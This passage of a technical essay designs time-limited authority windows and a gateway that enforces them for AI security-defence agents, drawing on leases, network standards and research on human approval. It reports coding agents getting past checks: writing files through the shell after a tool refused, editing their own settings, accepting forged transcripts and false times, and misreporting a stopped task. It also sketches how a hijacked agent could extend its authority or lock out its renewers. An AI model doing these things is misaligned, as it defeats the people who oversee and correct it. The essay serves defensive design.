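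The window is best set to expire when someone is at work. If the head of the SOC arrives at 06:00 and the window closes at 07:00, the system can send the renewal request on their arrival, with an hour left before the window closes. Extending the night window by one hour adds half an hour to the average life of an unnoticed fault, but renewal no longer depends on waking anyone.

When the system asks for renewal an hour early, the person may decide on evidence that is an hour old when the new window opens, so the system should alert them if anything important changes in between. A person who finds a fault at 06:10 should be able to withdraw the authority immediately instead of letting it run until 07:00. Early requests don't suit very short windows. With a one-hour window, the request would arrive as the window opens, when there is nothing from that window to review.

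### What the models leave out

In the first model, an attacker does the same harm in every hour it is free, which is wrong for anything that spreads. If the number of captured machines doubles every five minutes, one captured machine released an hour before a person looks becomes 4,096 on a large enough network. The formula therefore sets too short a time limit on actions against such threats. A team should keep these threats contained until a person reviews them, or be very sure that the software will catch them again.

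Attackers can also learn the schedule. If authority always ends at 06:00 and a person always renews it at 06:20, the best time to attack is 06:01. *FlipIt* (van Dijk, Juels and colleagues, 2013) treats this problem as a game between an attacker and a defender for control of a resource such as a password or a server. Either can take control at any time, and neither sees the other's move until making one of their own. Each player gains points for time in control and loses points for each move.

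Regular moves work well against an attacker who knows nothing about their timing, but an attacker who learns when the defender last moved can strike just after each move and keep control most of the time. If the defender draws the intervals from an exponential distribution, the time since the last move no longer helps the attacker predict the next one. In the experiments, a fixed wait followed by a random one worked better still. The analysis also shows that if each move uses few enough resources, the defender can move so often that the attacker does best to give up.

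In the game, defensive moves such as changing a password take back control. Renewing an agent's authority removes nobody from the network, so frequent renewal doesn't have the same deterrent effect. Random timing is still useful for effect lifetimes. In the supplier example with no reviewer, ending the block at a random time between five and seven hours loses less than 1% of the saving, and the attacker no longer knows exactly when to return. Random authority windows would be a nuisance for staff, and early renewal works better because it leaves no regular gap to exploit.

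Both models also treat alerts as independent, although many alerts can have the same cause. Suppose one detection rule isolates 50 laptops and each alert has an 80% chance of being true. If the alerts were independent, about ten isolations would be wrong. If they are all true or all false, depending on whether a software update triggered the rule, there is a 20% chance that all 50 are wrong. Isolating an entire sales department does more than 50 times as much harm as isolating one person's laptop, which raises $b$ and shortens the best lifetime. The review also takes longer, since an analyst who spends ten minutes on each laptop needs more than eight hours. The team should treat alerts from the same rule as a single decision and review the rule first.

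### Research on when to respond

Researchers have long studied the timing of defence, but mostly to decide when to start an action, not when to end it. *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems* (2025) treats this as an optimal stopping problem, in which the defender watches evidence accumulate and chooses when to act. If the defender acts too early, customers lose service needlessly, and if too late, the intruder is already inside. In the basic case, the attacker starts at a random time and follows a fixed plan. *Learning Security Strategies through Game Play and Optimal Stopping* (2022) lets the attacker choose when to start and stop. The defender has a limited number of actions and takes the least disruptive first. The last action cuts off all outside access, for customers as well as the intruder.

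That order also affects how long an action's effects should last. A total cut-off has a much larger $b$ than blocking one address, so it should end sooner or need a person's approval. Neither work gives a number that a team could copy into its settings, because the best timing depends on the costs and how the attacker behaves.

A security team often doesn't know how the attacker behaves. *When to Reset Your Keys* (2016) criticises *FlipIt* for needing detailed knowledge of the attacker and proposes algorithms that learn good timing from the limited feedback a defender gets. A team can do the same informally by adjusting the length of its windows as it handles more cases.

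Hindsight can be misleading. In *Gather or Act?*, Mohammadi Ruzbahani (2026) simulated 1,990 faults and disturbances at a chemical plant. In a typical case, a group of sensor readings stops changing because either a network link has failed or a module has frozen. Tracing the link takes two minutes and would show which, while the wrong repair wastes most of an hour as the plant drifts towards a shutdown.

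Gathering evidence first was the best choice in only about 1% of decisions when the simulation scored each choice with the true cause already known. Mohammadi Ruzbahani then scored the choices in ambiguous cases using only what the defender could have known, and gathering evidence first was best in 15.5% of them. In a harder set of cases with no backup channel for the readings, it was best in 33.1%. A stopgap such as a backup channel evidently makes it less urgent to identify the cause before acting, and temporary containment has a similar effect in a network.

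These were faults rather than attacks, and an intruder who forges evidence would violate the method's assumptions. But the warning about hindsight still applies when a security team reviews old cases. Once the team knows an alert was false, a four-hour block looks wasteful, even if it was the right decision at 02:10.

### A procedure for choosing both lengths

1. Group the actions by how the threat ends. Blocks on addresses that guess passwords belong together, since those attackers soon move on. Isolated machines with an intruder's program on them need a group of their own.

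2. For each group, collect the last 20 or so cases and estimate $p$, $a$, $b$ and $m$. Twenty cases are few, but they are often enough. If 16 of the 20 alerts were true, the real rate could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 94%, yet the lifetime in the supplier example would move only between 5.3 and 6.3 hours. Count the system's mistakes before anyone corrects them. Azevedo shows how corrections can hide poor performance: if reviewers catch 70% of the errors of a system that is right two thirds of the time, it appears to be right 90% of the time.

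3. Set the effect lifetime. If the threat remains until someone removes it, hold the action until review and set a time at which a second person gets the alert. Otherwise, calculate $T^*$ and add some random variation. If the result is much shorter than the time people need to respond, check $b$ first, because a narrower block may cost less and can last longer.

4. Set the authority window to expire when an accountable person is at work. Send the request early enough to cover the 95th percentile of reply times. Then count the renewals per day. If there are too many for people to examine properly, lengthen the windows for low-risk workflows first.

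5. Check the two lengths against each other. An eight-hour window and a six-hour lifetime allow a repeated mistake to last up to 14 hours. If that is too long, shorten one of them. The authority window should also stay open after a block ends, so that the system can impose it again.

6. Replay the last quarter's incidents on paper with the new settings. Count the attacks that would have met a lapse, the live threats that a timer would have released and the mistakes that it would have ended. Judge each case by what the team knew at the time.

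7. Review the settings every quarter, and immediately after a change to the AI model, the detection rules or the network. If attacks resume soon after blocks end, lengthen the effect lifetime. If most of the blocks that reach their time limit turn out to be false positives, improve the detection rule or shorten the lifetime. If authority lapses although the accountable person wanted to renew it, ask earlier or move the expiry time before making the window longer. Change one length at a time, or the next review won't show which change made the difference.

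## Enforcing the limit in software

The easiest way to give an AI agent a time limit is to write it into the agent's instructions, for example that it may isolate laptops until 06:00. This doesn't enforce the limit, because the model receives the instructions along with the logs and any text an intruder has planted in them, and it may or may not comply. Rules in a prompt fail all three criteria that James Anderson set out for computer security in 1972, which Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) use in *Ring-0 by Default* to judge safeguards for AI agents. A check must cover every route to whatever it protects, the program under control must be unable to alter it, and it must be simple enough for people to verify.

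The limit therefore has to run in a separate program, where the agent can't set the clock or issue a renewal. Most of the parts already exist, though engineers built them for other purposes.

### Leases

A lease is a grant that expires unless the holder gets it extended. *Leases* (Gray and Cheriton, 1989) proposed the idea for workstations that keep local copies of files from a shared server. A local copy is fast to read but goes out of date when someone changes the original. For the length of the lease, say ten seconds, the server lets nobody change the file without the workstation's approval, so the workstation can use its copy without checking. After that, it has to go back to the server, which extends the lease and sends the new version if the file has changed.

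The lease helps when the workstation crashes. The server can't get approval from a dead machine, so it waits for the lease to run out and then allows the change, without having to work out whether the machine is dead or only slow. If the promise were permanent, the server would have to wait indefinitely or break it. The Andrew file system of the 1980s broke the promise, and a workstation that had lost contact could go on using old data for up to ten minutes.

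An authority window is a lease on the power to act, so it ends on time even if its holder crashes or drops off the network.

Gray and Cheriton also worked out how long a lease should last. A longer lease means fewer requests for extension, but a crashed holder blocks everyone else for longer. If $N$ workstations each read a file $R$ times a second and a lease is usable for $t$ seconds, the server handles

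$$\frac{2NR}{1 + Rt}$$

extension messages per second. The 2 counts the request and the reply, and the denominator is the number of reads that share one request. The researchers measured 0.864 reads a second on their own system. At that rate, a five-second lease cuts the messages to 19% of what they would be with no lease, ten seconds cuts them to 10%, and 30 seconds to 4%. Gray and Cheriton settled on about ten seconds, which put the server's total load within 5% of what a lease without end would give.

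The ten-second figure does not apply to a security team, because each extension in that system took a few milliseconds of computer time, while a renewal takes a person minutes. But the trade-off is similar for authority windows, where the first increase in length saves most of the renewal work.

Leases work if the holder stops when its time is up, and Gray and Cheriton exclude failures in which a machine behaves arbitrarily. But a hijacked agent can behave arbitrarily, and it would keep acting after its lease expired. The program that carries out the agent's commands therefore has to check the lease itself.

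### An internet standard with expiry built in

The closest working model for automated defence is a standard for stopping distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, in which many hijacked machines flood a target with traffic. The target usually can't stop the flood alone because its own internet connection is full, so it needs its provider to filter the traffic upstream. *Distributed Denial-of-Service Open Threat Signaling (DOTS) Signal Channel Specification* (RFC 9132; Boucadair, Shallow and Reddy.K, 2021) defines how software on the target's side (the client) asks software on the provider's side (the server) for that help.

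Suppose a flood hits the company's web shop at 02:10, and its firewall sends a request with the shop's address and the required lifetime in seconds. The standard recommends 3,600, which is long enough that refreshing doesn't burden the client but short enough that the request ends in good time if the client "has unexpectedly quit". If the firewall crashes at 02:30, the filtering stops at 03:10.

A client can request indefinite filtering by setting the lifetime to −1, but the server may refuse as a matter of policy, and the client must be prepared for that. A lifetime of zero is invalid. The server, which does the filtering, decides how long it lasts, whatever the client requested. Its reply gives the lifetime granted, and its later status messages give the time remaining.

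The client keeps the filtering going by sending the same request again. The server rejects the refresh unless every field except the lifetime matches the original. To protect a second address, the client must make a new request with a new number. This rule is worth copying because it stops a routine extension from widening the permission.

RFC 9132 doesn't require a person to send the refresh. The firewall can repeat its request every 50 minutes for a month, and the standard treats that as normal operation. The server authenticates the client, but this identifies only the machine that sent the request and doesn't show whether anyone has looked at the attack. A client's report on how well the filtering is working also counts as a refresh, even when it shows that the attack traffic has gone. A provider could add human renewal by accepting automatic refreshes for four hours, for example, and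 then requiring a login by a named person at the customer.

When the client cancels, the server acknowledges at once but may keep filtering for another 120 seconds by default. This delay prevents traffic routes from switching back and forth if the client reverses the cancellation or the attack comes in bursts. If the client requests filtering again within that period, the server may double the delay, up to a maximum of 300 seconds.

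The client can also arrange filtering that starts only if contact is lost. It sends the request in advance, with immediate filtering turned off, and the two sides exchange short "heartbeat" messages. The recommended settings are a heartbeat every 30 seconds with 15 missed ones allowed, so the server treats contact as lost and starts filtering after about seven and a half minutes of silence. If the server still receives messages from the client but gets no answer to its own, it must treat the connection as alive, since a flood often blocks traffic in only one direction. The server must not stop filtering just because contact returns. Filtering continues until the client cancels it, its lifetime ends or another normal reason to stop arises.

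One feature of the standard would be dangerous in an authority window. The settings for the connection between client and server have their own expiry time, but Boucadair and colleagues suspend the effects of expiry during an attack so that it doesn't break the connection. If a security team made the same exception for authority, a defence system that decides whether an attack is under way could extend its own authority by reporting one.

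### Commands with a duration, and changes that undo themselves

The *OpenC2 Language Specification v2.0* (2024), a draft from the industry standards body OASIS, defines a common language for commands to firewalls, endpoint software and other security tools. Each command specifies an action, such as "deny" or "contain", and a target, such as an address or a device. The sender can also set any two of the start time, stop time and duration, and the receiving tool works out the third.

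The start time, stop time and duration are all optional. If the sender leaves them out, OASIS sets the start to now, the stop to never and the duration to infinity. Under RFC 9132, by contrast, a request without a lifetime is an error. An agent that blocks the supplier's address through OpenC2 and omits the duration therefore blocks it permanently. A team using OpenC2 can prevent this by having an intermediate program reject any "deny" or "contain" command without a duration. The draft also has a "cancel" action, which invalidates an earlier command, and recommends digital signatures on messages so that a tool can check who sent the command.

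Network engineers use a related safeguard when they change the settings of a distant router, because a mistake can cut off the connection they need to repair it. With a "confirmed commit", the router applies the change but restores the old settings unless a confirmation arrives in time. Enns, Bjorklund and colleagues (2011) made this part of an internet standard in *Network Configuration Protocol (NETCONF)*. The default time limit is 600 seconds, according to the text reproduced in the RFC Editor's *RFC Errata* (2013). The router also restores the old settings if the session that made the change ends before the confirmation arrives, unless the sender marked the change as persistent.

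An automated defender could use this to change a firewall provisionally. If nobody confirms the new rule within ten minutes, the firewall removes it. Here too, though, software can supply the confirmation. *Commit the Candidate Configuration Only After Confirmation Using NETCONF*, documentation from the network equipment maker Juniper, explains that a client program can postpone the rollback indefinitely by repeating the provisional commit before each deadline.

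The standard also lets a repeated or final commit introduce further changes, which RFC 9132 forbids in a refresh. An agent that extends a provisional firewall rule could add a second rule in the same message, and a person who confirms the first would confirm both. A team should compare the settings before and after and refuse a confirmation that alters anything else.

The timing of the warning also matters. In *junos config commit question* (DeLong, 2022), an exchange on a network operators' mailing list, one engineer complains that Juniper's command line beeps only after it has undone the changes, when a minute's notice would have saved the work. DeLong replies that the router stores both the provisional change and the rollback as full versions, so a single command brings the change back. A defence system should likewise store a block that lapses by oversight, so that a person can restore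 it without rebuilding it.

### Authority passed from one agent to another

Large defence systems may use several agents. Suppose the head of the SOC lets a coordinating agent isolate laptops and disable accounts until 06:00. At 05:30, the coordinating agent hands the isolation work to a second agent for an hour. If the second agent's permission runs to 06:30, the coordinating agent has extended the time limit set by the head of the SOC.

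Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, prevents this by treating the acting party as a whole chain, from the person to the last agent. For each link $i$, the chain records who it is, which capabilities $K_i$ it holds, when it received them ($t_i$) and how long they last ($\tau_i$). Each link's capabilities must be a subset of those of the link before:

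$$K_{i+1} \subseteq K_i.$$

The software enforces this at the moment of delegation, and it rejects a rule that would give the next agent more as malformed. When an agent tries to act, its effective authority is whatever all the links have in common, limited to capabilities that have not expired. It follows that the authority of the whole chain ends with its earliest expiry,

$$\text{end} = \min_i\,(t_i + \tau_i).$$

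In the example, that is 06:00. The hour the second agent received doesn't change this. That agent can't disable accounts because the coordinating agent didn't pass on permission to do so.

Current coding agents instead pass all their permissions to the sub-agents they start. Li and colleagues tested Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, which run commands on a programmer's computer. In all 45 runs, a sub-agent could write outside its permitted folder exactly when its parent could. A team that builds a defence system on such tools therefore has to narrow the sub-agents' permissions itself.

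Tallam's chain also has a gap, because it checks a delegation against a record of what each party held when it delegated, even if the party has since lost the capability. If the head of the SOC withdraws the coordinating agent's authority at 03:00, an existing delegation to a second agent could remain formally valid until it expires. Short delegations reduce the problem, and checking the current state of the window before each command removes it. The check takes almost no time, as Tallam's test implementation took less than ten microseconds per decision. Tallam has tested only that core, not a complete system with live agents.

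### A clock the agent cannot set

Enforcing an expiry requires knowing the time. An AI agent learns the date only from text, in its instructions or in a tool's output. Li and colleagues tested whether false text could mislead the three coding agents, all running the same model, about the date.

In the first test, the researchers put a false date in a note and gave the agents two tasks that depended on the date, renewing a security certificate and respecting a freeze on changes. The note did not change any decision in 30 runs, because the agents ran the computer's own date command. In the second test, a tool returned a false time, and the agents accepted it in all 15 runs. In 15 control runs, the tool returned the true time and the agents used the correct date.

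Fifteen runs across three products is a small sample, and Li and colleagues point out that five successes out of five are compatible with a true rate as low as 57%. But the design choice doesn't depend on the exact rate. If the agent decides whether its window is still open, an intruder who controls one of its tools may be able to keep the window open. An agent that can't run commands has no second source to check the tool's output against.

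The paper's remedy comes from operating systems. The program that enforces the limit should use a monotonic clock, which counts forward from when the machine starts and which nobody can turn back, and should set its calendar time from an authenticated source. The program, rather than the model, should make every decision that depends on time.

Local time causes errors even without an attacker. A window from 22:00 to 06:00 in London lasts nine hours on the night in October when the clocks go back, and seven on the night in March when they go forward. Storing the end of a window in universal time is safer.

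Clock differences can cause errors when one machine grants a block and another times it, for example when a central program grants the block and the laptop's own software times it. Gray and Cheriton distinguish harmless clock errors from dangerous ones. If the holder's clock runs fast, it stops early and only has to request another grant. If the holder's clock runs slow or the server's runs fast, the holder keeps using a grant that has expired by the server's clock. Sending a duration instead of an end time avoids most of this, since the clocks then need to run at nearly the same speed but can show different times. A clock that loses one second a day is a third of a second behind after eight hours.

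The holder should also allow for delivery. If the server grants $t_s$ seconds, the time the holder can safely use is

$$t_c = \max\bigl(0,\; t_s - (\text{delivery time}) - \varepsilon\bigr),$$

where $\varepsilon$ allows for differences between the clocks. On an office network the correction is tiny. It matters if an attacker can hold messages back, because a device that starts counting when the grant arrives would gain three hours from a grant held up for three hours. A device that counts from the moment it sent its request can't gain time this way.

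### Putting the check outside the agent

A gateway combines these parts. It is a small program between the agent and the security tools, and it holds the passwords and keys that the tools require. The agent has none, so it can isolate a laptop only by sending the command to the gateway.

The gateway must be the agent's only route to the systems it controls. When Li and colleagues asked Gemini CLI to write a file outside its permitted folder, the model wrote it through the command line in all five runs, in four of them after its file tool had refused. The agent got round the check without being hijacked. A defence agent that can reach the firewall's administration page with a saved password could likewise bypass the gateway after its window closes.

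In the pseudocode below, the window is always in one of four states: active, renewal requested, renewed or lapsed. "Renewed" means a person has approved the next window while the current one is still running.

```
# This code runs on a machine the agent cannot log in to.
# The agent cannot write to state, end, window_no, limits or renewers.
# now() reads the gateway's own clock.
```

open_window(start):
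    end = start + WINDOW
    window_no = window_no + 1
    state = ACTIVE

check_clock():                      # every second and before every request
    if state == ACTIVE and now() >= end - LEAD:
        state = RENEWAL_REQUESTED
        notify(accountable_person, window_no, gateway_log)
    if now() >= end:
        if state == RENEWED: open_window(end)
        else:                state = LAPSED

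on renewal(request):
    check_clock()
    person = verify_fresh_login(request)
    refuse unless person is in renewers
    refuse unless request.window_no == window_no
    refuse unless request.limits == limits
    log(person, now(), window_no)
    if state == RENEWAL_REQUESTED: state = RENEWED
    else if state == LAPSED:       open_window(now())

on withdrawal(request):
    refuse unless verify_fresh_login(request) is in renewers
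    end = now()
    window_no = window_no + 1       # cancels approvals already on their way
    state = LAPSED

on command(cmd):                    # from the agent
    check_clock()
    refuse unless cmd is within limits
    refuse unless cmd.lifetime fits the rule for this action
    if now() < end: execute(cmd)
    else:           apply_expiry_rule(cmd)
```

With `LEAD` set to one hour, a window that closes at 07:00 moves to `RENEWAL_REQUESTED` at 06:00. An approval at 06:15 moves it to `RENEWED`, and the next window opens at 07:00. Without an approval, the expiry rule in this version either refuses the first command after 07:00 or passes it to an analyst. Separate timers in the gateway end the earlier actions.

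The window number stops anyone from recording an approval and sending it again the next day. Comparing the limits applies the rule from RFC 9132, so a person who means to extend one permission can't unknowingly extend a wider one. Changing the limits requires a separate procedure.

The `verify_fresh_login` line ensures that a person makes the renewal. A certificate or stored password isn't enough, because any software that can read it can use it to renew. The person should log in again for each renewal from a device the agent can't operate, preferably by touching a hardware key. Approval by chat message or email is also weak if the agent can read and send messages as that person.

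The agent must also have no power over the people who control it. If it is allowed to disable accounts, a false positive or an intruder's provocation could cause it to disable every renewer's account, leaving nobody able to withdraw its authority. An agent allowed to create accounts or reset passwords could make itself a renewer. The renewers' accounts, the list of renewers and the gateway must therefore be off limits too.

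The same goes for the files where the gateway keeps its state. With approval prompts switched off, all three coding agents edited their own settings files in five out of five runs. Li and colleagues also found that Codex CLI stores its AI reviewer's verdicts in a file the agent can write to. If the window's end time were stored in such a file, the agent could change it with one command.

### When nobody can be reached

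An unanswered renewal request is the simplest case, because the agent's authority lapses when the time window ends. A broken connection is harder to handle because an attacker may have caused it. If losing contact extends the agent's authority, an attacker who has hijacked the agent has a reason to cut the connection, but if losing contact ends that authority, so does an attacker who wants to stop the agent.

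The advance request in RFC 9132 suggests a compromise. While contact is good, the accountable person approves a smaller set of actions for use only if contact fails. For example, the system might then be allowed to isolate up to five laptops over the next two hours, but not to touch any servers or accounts. This set should always be narrower than the normal one, so that a hijacked agent gains nothing by cutting the connection, and it needs its own time limit. Reconnecting shouldn't release the isolated laptops, because it isn't evidence that the intruder has gone.

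The gateway also has to distinguish a failed connection from a person who hasn't responded. If the notification service confirms delivery and nobody answers, the gateway should send the request to someone else. If nothing confirms delivery, it should try a different route, such as a phone call over the mobile network, so that an intruder who has taken over the company's email can't block a renewal request.

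Approval software differs in what it does when nobody responds. Tallam defines a "pause", which ends when a condition is met or a timeout runs out, and an "escalation", which waits for an answer from a person or another authority. The agent carries on after a pause times out, so if a team uses a pause with a timeout to wait for approval, the agent will proceed even if nobody approves.

Some coding agents use a second AI model as the reviewer, which can also fail. Li and colleagues tested the programs that run two such reviewers against five kinds of failure, including an empty reply, a dropped connection and 100 seconds without a response. In all ten combinations, the program blocked the action after one to three minutes of retries. Blocking is the right default when a coding agent is about to delete files, but in a network under attack, blocking a defensive action leaves the intruder free.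 The retries also take longer than the fastest attackers need to reach a second machine. A defence system should immediately treat a missing reviewer as a lapse and call a person, instead of retrying without alerting anyone.

### After a restart

If a gateway lost its state when it restarted and opened a new time window each time, anyone able to crash it once a night could extend the agent's authority indefinitely.

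Gray and Cheriton dealt with the opposite problem. A file server that restarts must honour the leases it granted before the crash, or it will allow changes that those leases forbid. Their simple solution is to store only the length of the longest lease granted, and to block all changes for that long after a restart. With ten-second leases, the delay is ten seconds. They would keep a full record on disk only if leases lasted much longer than a restart. An eight-hour authority window lasts that much longer, so the gateway should save its state, the end of the window and the window number whenever any of them changes.

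The monotonic clock restarts from zero when the machine reboots, so the gateway then needs calendar time from an authenticated source. Without it, the gateway can't tell whether 06:00 has passed, and the safe course is to start in the lapsed state and alert the on-call person. An attacker who can both crash the gateway and block its time source could therefore switch off automated response. The alert should say that the gateway restarted without authenticated time, because that is suspicious in itself.

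The gateway must also recover the timers on individual actions. It should save each block and its end time before sending the command, because if it sent the command first and crashed before saving, no timer would end the block. After restarting, it compares its saved list with the blocks the security tools report, ends those that expired while it was down, and shows a person any block that isn't on the list.

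Devices that enforce a block themselves may drop it when they restart. The 2011 text of the NETCONF standard requires a device that reboots before a change is confirmed to restore its old settings. This is sensible for an engineer who has made a mistake, but it also lets an intruder who can reboot a firewall clear a provisional block. A correction that the RFC Editor has held for a future version would exempt changes marked as persistent.

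If the agent restarts, the gateway needn't do anything, because the window isn't stored in the agent. Storing it there could let an intruder extend it. Li and colleagues tested three coding agents that save a transcript of their work and reload it to resume. When they inserted forged entries in the right format, each agent loaded them as messages from the user in all eight of its runs. An intruder could likewise forge an entry in which the head of the SOC extends the window until Friday. The agent might accept the entry, but the gateway would still refuse any command sent after the original window closed.

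### Actions under way when the window closes

The gateway checks the time immediately before it executes a command, so a queued command can't run after the time window closes. But the window can still close partway through an action that takes several commands. Disabling a hijacked account, for instance, may take three steps: blocking new logins, ending open sessions and cancelling access keys. If the window closes after the first step, the intruder is still connected through an open session, while the account's owner can no longer log in.

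The gateway therefore shouldn't stop an action with several steps at the exact second the limit expires. It can treat the whole sequence as one command, check the time once at the start and let it finish. To prevent this from becoming a loophole, each sequence needs a fixed list of steps and a maximum running time. If the maximum is two minutes, the agent's authority ends at 06:02 at the latest, much like the wind-down in RFC 9132. An open-ended task such as "contain this incident" doesn't qualify, because the agent could keep adding steps after the limit has passed.

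If a sequence of actions fails halfway, the software needs to be able to undo the steps it has already taken. Tallam proposes that it save the state before each action, pair each step with one that reverses it, and require explicit permission for steps that cannot be reversed. Reversal is harder when several agents work at once. If one agent has disabled an account and a second has since reset its password, undoing only the first step may let someone in with credentials that nobody has checked.

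Sometimes the gateway can't confirm whether an action happened. For example, it might send an isolation command one second before the window closes, then lose the connection before the reply arrives. Resending the command may count as a new action, but otherwise the laptop may stay connected. If each command carries a unique number, the endpoint software can detect a repeat and report the result without acting twice. The gateway can then resend the command to complete the original action without starting a new one.

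The gateway should also confirm that whatever it stops has stopped. When Li and colleagues told Claude Code to stop a background task, the tool reported success and removed the task from its list, but the process kept running. Similarly, a script started by the agent could keep blocking addresses after the time limit expires, without appearing on any list. The gateway should therefore look for the process itself, and cancel the keys it issued for the task so that any script still running can no longer change anything.

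## Making renewal a real decision

If renewal becomes a habit, the window never closes in practice. The gateway's log can show that the head of the SOC logged in at 06:15, touched a hardware key and extended the window, but not whether they read anything first.

### How often people catch a bad request

The best recent data come from coding agents, which ask a programmer's permission before running commands. The AI company Anthropic reports in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that users approve 97% of these requests. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* quotes an earlier figure of 93%. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* attributes such approvals to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

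Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic therefore also ran an experiment, in which a research vendor hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one request changed to a clearly dangerous command that would not run even if approved. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

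A software classifier that judged the same commands blocked 937 of them, or 89%. The testers refused only six that the classifier allowed, so requiring approval from both would have stopped 943. The human check would have added about half a percentage point.

Anthropic used these results to justify making the classifier the default in its product. The testers were also working on a project that wasn't theirs, where a mistake could do no harm. Those who had answered 50 requests may have clicked fastest from the start, so fatigue may not explain the whole decline. But even early in a session, testers approved about five in six dangerous commands, although the danger was in the text in front of them. The problem with a renewal request is often harder to see. For example, someone may have moved a server onto the sales network.

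People also find ways to stop permission requests. Anthropic reports that 62% of its users have switched them off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. Surapani and colleagues warn that too many requests can lead people to do this.

Research on other tasks also supports this, though less strongly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment on automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output and discount information that contradicts it. The 2,784 participants, who were checking an AI system's suggestions, corrected fewer errors when correcting them took extra effort or when they viewed AI more favourably. Both conditions could easily apply to a manager who chose the defence system and has to fill in a form to refuse a renewal.

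Some evidence suggests that experts do better. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. Five of the nine recruited online workers for tasks they had no stake in, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. Studies that gave experts a task from their own work found much weaker bias, and these included all four that found none. Security staff deciding about their own network may therefore do better than Anthropic's testers.

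Direct tests on security teams are scarce. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) describes a planned trial, with 25 students and 15 practitioners, of whether a better display of a model's reliability helps people judge alerts. The paper's results come from simulation. Until someone runs such tests on renewal, a team has to measure its own reviewers' performance.

### What makes people look

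Anthropic's users reject only 3% of requests to run a command, but they reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval. The gap probably overstates the difference in attention, because rejecting a plan may only mean that the user prefers another approach. But it shows that people push back when a request describes a whole piece of work and they have an opinion about it. A renewal request should resemble a plan by covering a whole night's work and offering alternatives to a plain yes.

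Refusing should also take no more effort than approving. The gateway described earlier rejects any renewal that changes the action limits, so a person who wants to narrow them has to go through a separate procedure. Many will approve the old limits instead. The gateway should let the person remove an action or a group of machines on the same screen, since removals cannot widen the system's authority.

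The *International AI Safety Report 2026* suggests helping users form accurate expectations of how well a system performs, but only as a potential remedy, so a team should not assume it will work. A renewal request could start with the system's record, for example that 34 of its last 40 isolations were correct.

Security Management's *The Authority Gap* argues that a person who reviews a fast agent's individual decisions only rubber-stamps them, and that people should audit the rules and guardrails instead. The article offers no data. Renewal fits its advice fairly well, because the person reviews a permission and a sample of its results instead of every action.

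Given Anthropic's figures, a team should assume that people will approve some bad renewals, and limit the system's actions so that the damage is tolerable when they do. Software can also reject some requests before a person sees them, for instance when several hours of logs are missing or a server migration is due that night, but it should never be able to approve a renewal.

### Emergencies that outlive their causes

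Renewal requires very little under the US National Emergencies Act. A president who declares an emergency gains powers set out in other laws. According to the Act's text on govinfo, the US government's publishing site, the emergency ends on its anniversary unless, in the 90 days before, the president publishes a notice that it will continue and sends the notice to Congress.

Presidents send these notices routinely. The Brennan Center's June 2026 list, *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act*, includes at least 44 emergencies that the president had continued in the previous 12 months. Of these, 24 began more than ten years ago, and 12 began more than 20 years ago. The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting* puts the total in force at 48, compared with the 30 that Aftergood (2019) reported in *National Emergencies, and More from CRS*.

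The oldest national emergency still in force dates from November 1979, when Iran was holding American hostages. Iran released them in January 1981, but every president since has renewed the emergency (Little, 2025). In September 2026 Donald Trump made the 25th consecutive annual renewal of the emergency declared after the attacks of 11 September 2001, on the grounds that "the terrorist threat continues" (Zhang, 2026). The 2024 notice, reproduced in CounselStack's *Declarations of Future National Emergencies*, used the same words.

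Diamond (2026) reports in *One Emergency After Another* that Trump extended a national energy emergency in January 2026 without explanation. Congress could originally end an emergency without the president's signature, but a 1983 Supreme Court ruling removed that power, so Congress now needs a two-thirds majority to override a veto.

Some emergency declarations that nobody wanted to keep have ended by expiring. The Brennan Center found no sign that any president continued the emergency declared for the 2009 H1N1 flu pandemic. It also records an emergency concerning Iran that technically lapsed for two months in 2018 because the renewal notice came late.

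### Restraint orders that need a fresh examination

US hospitals work under much tighter limits when they restrain a violent patient or lock one in a room alone. As of July 2026, the federal rule in eCFR's *Condition of participation* limits each order to four hours for an adult, two for a child aged 9 to 17 and one for a younger child. Staff may renew the order for up to 24 hours in total. After that, a doctor or another licensed practitioner must see and assess the patient before writing a new order.

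A doctor, other practitioner or trained nurse must also see the patient face to face within an hour of the restraint starting. Staff must end the restraint as early as possible, even if the order has not expired. The patient's record must include what made the restraint necessary, any milder measures that staff tried, how the patient responded and why the restraint continued.

The rule doesn't require a thorough examination at every renewal. Within the first 24 hours, a practitioner can renew an adult's four-hour order five times before the rule requires a new in-person assessment. For restraints that protect the physical safety of a nonviolent patient, the rule leaves renewal to hospital policy.

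The main difference from the emergencies law is that a doctor must assess the patient's current condition and record a reason for renewing, whereas a president only has to state that the emergency continues. A security team can copy the doctor's requirement, along with the duty to end an action early and the combination of light renewals with a thorough one each day.

The comparison has limits because the two systems regulate different things. A declared emergency allows future actions, so it resembles an authority window, while a restraint order resembles the effect lifetime of one isolation. Hospitals are not allowed to write restraint as a standing order. If security teams followed that rule strictly, they could not authorise isolations in advance.

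Renewing a measure for many years isn't always a failure either. Many of the American emergencies support sanctions, which a government may have good reason to keep for decades. It is also harder to tell when an isolation can safely end than when a restraint can, because an analyst can't see a hidden intruder the way a doctor can see that a patient has calmed down. Ending a restraint early usually benefits the patient, but ending an isolation early may let an attacker back in. The hospital rule also describes what staff must do, and isn't evidence that they do it well.

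### What a renewal request should show

The table shows an invented request that reaches the head of the SOC at 06:00, for a window that closes at 07:00.

| Part of the request | Example | What might justify refusing or narrowing |
|---|---|---|
| Actions taken | Isolated the sales manager's laptop at 02:10; blocked a supplier's address at 02:30 | More actions than usual, or several from one detection rule |
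| Evidence now | The password-stealing program is still on the laptop; the case against the supplier rests on one server's log | Evidence that nobody has updated since the action, or gaps in the logs |
| Harm to users | The manager has no laptop for a 09:00 meeting; 14 expected orders have not arrived | Harm that exceeds what the action is likely to prevent |
| What a lapse would do | The laptop stays isolated; analysts approve new isolations until someone renews | Enough analysts are on duty to approve actions themselves |
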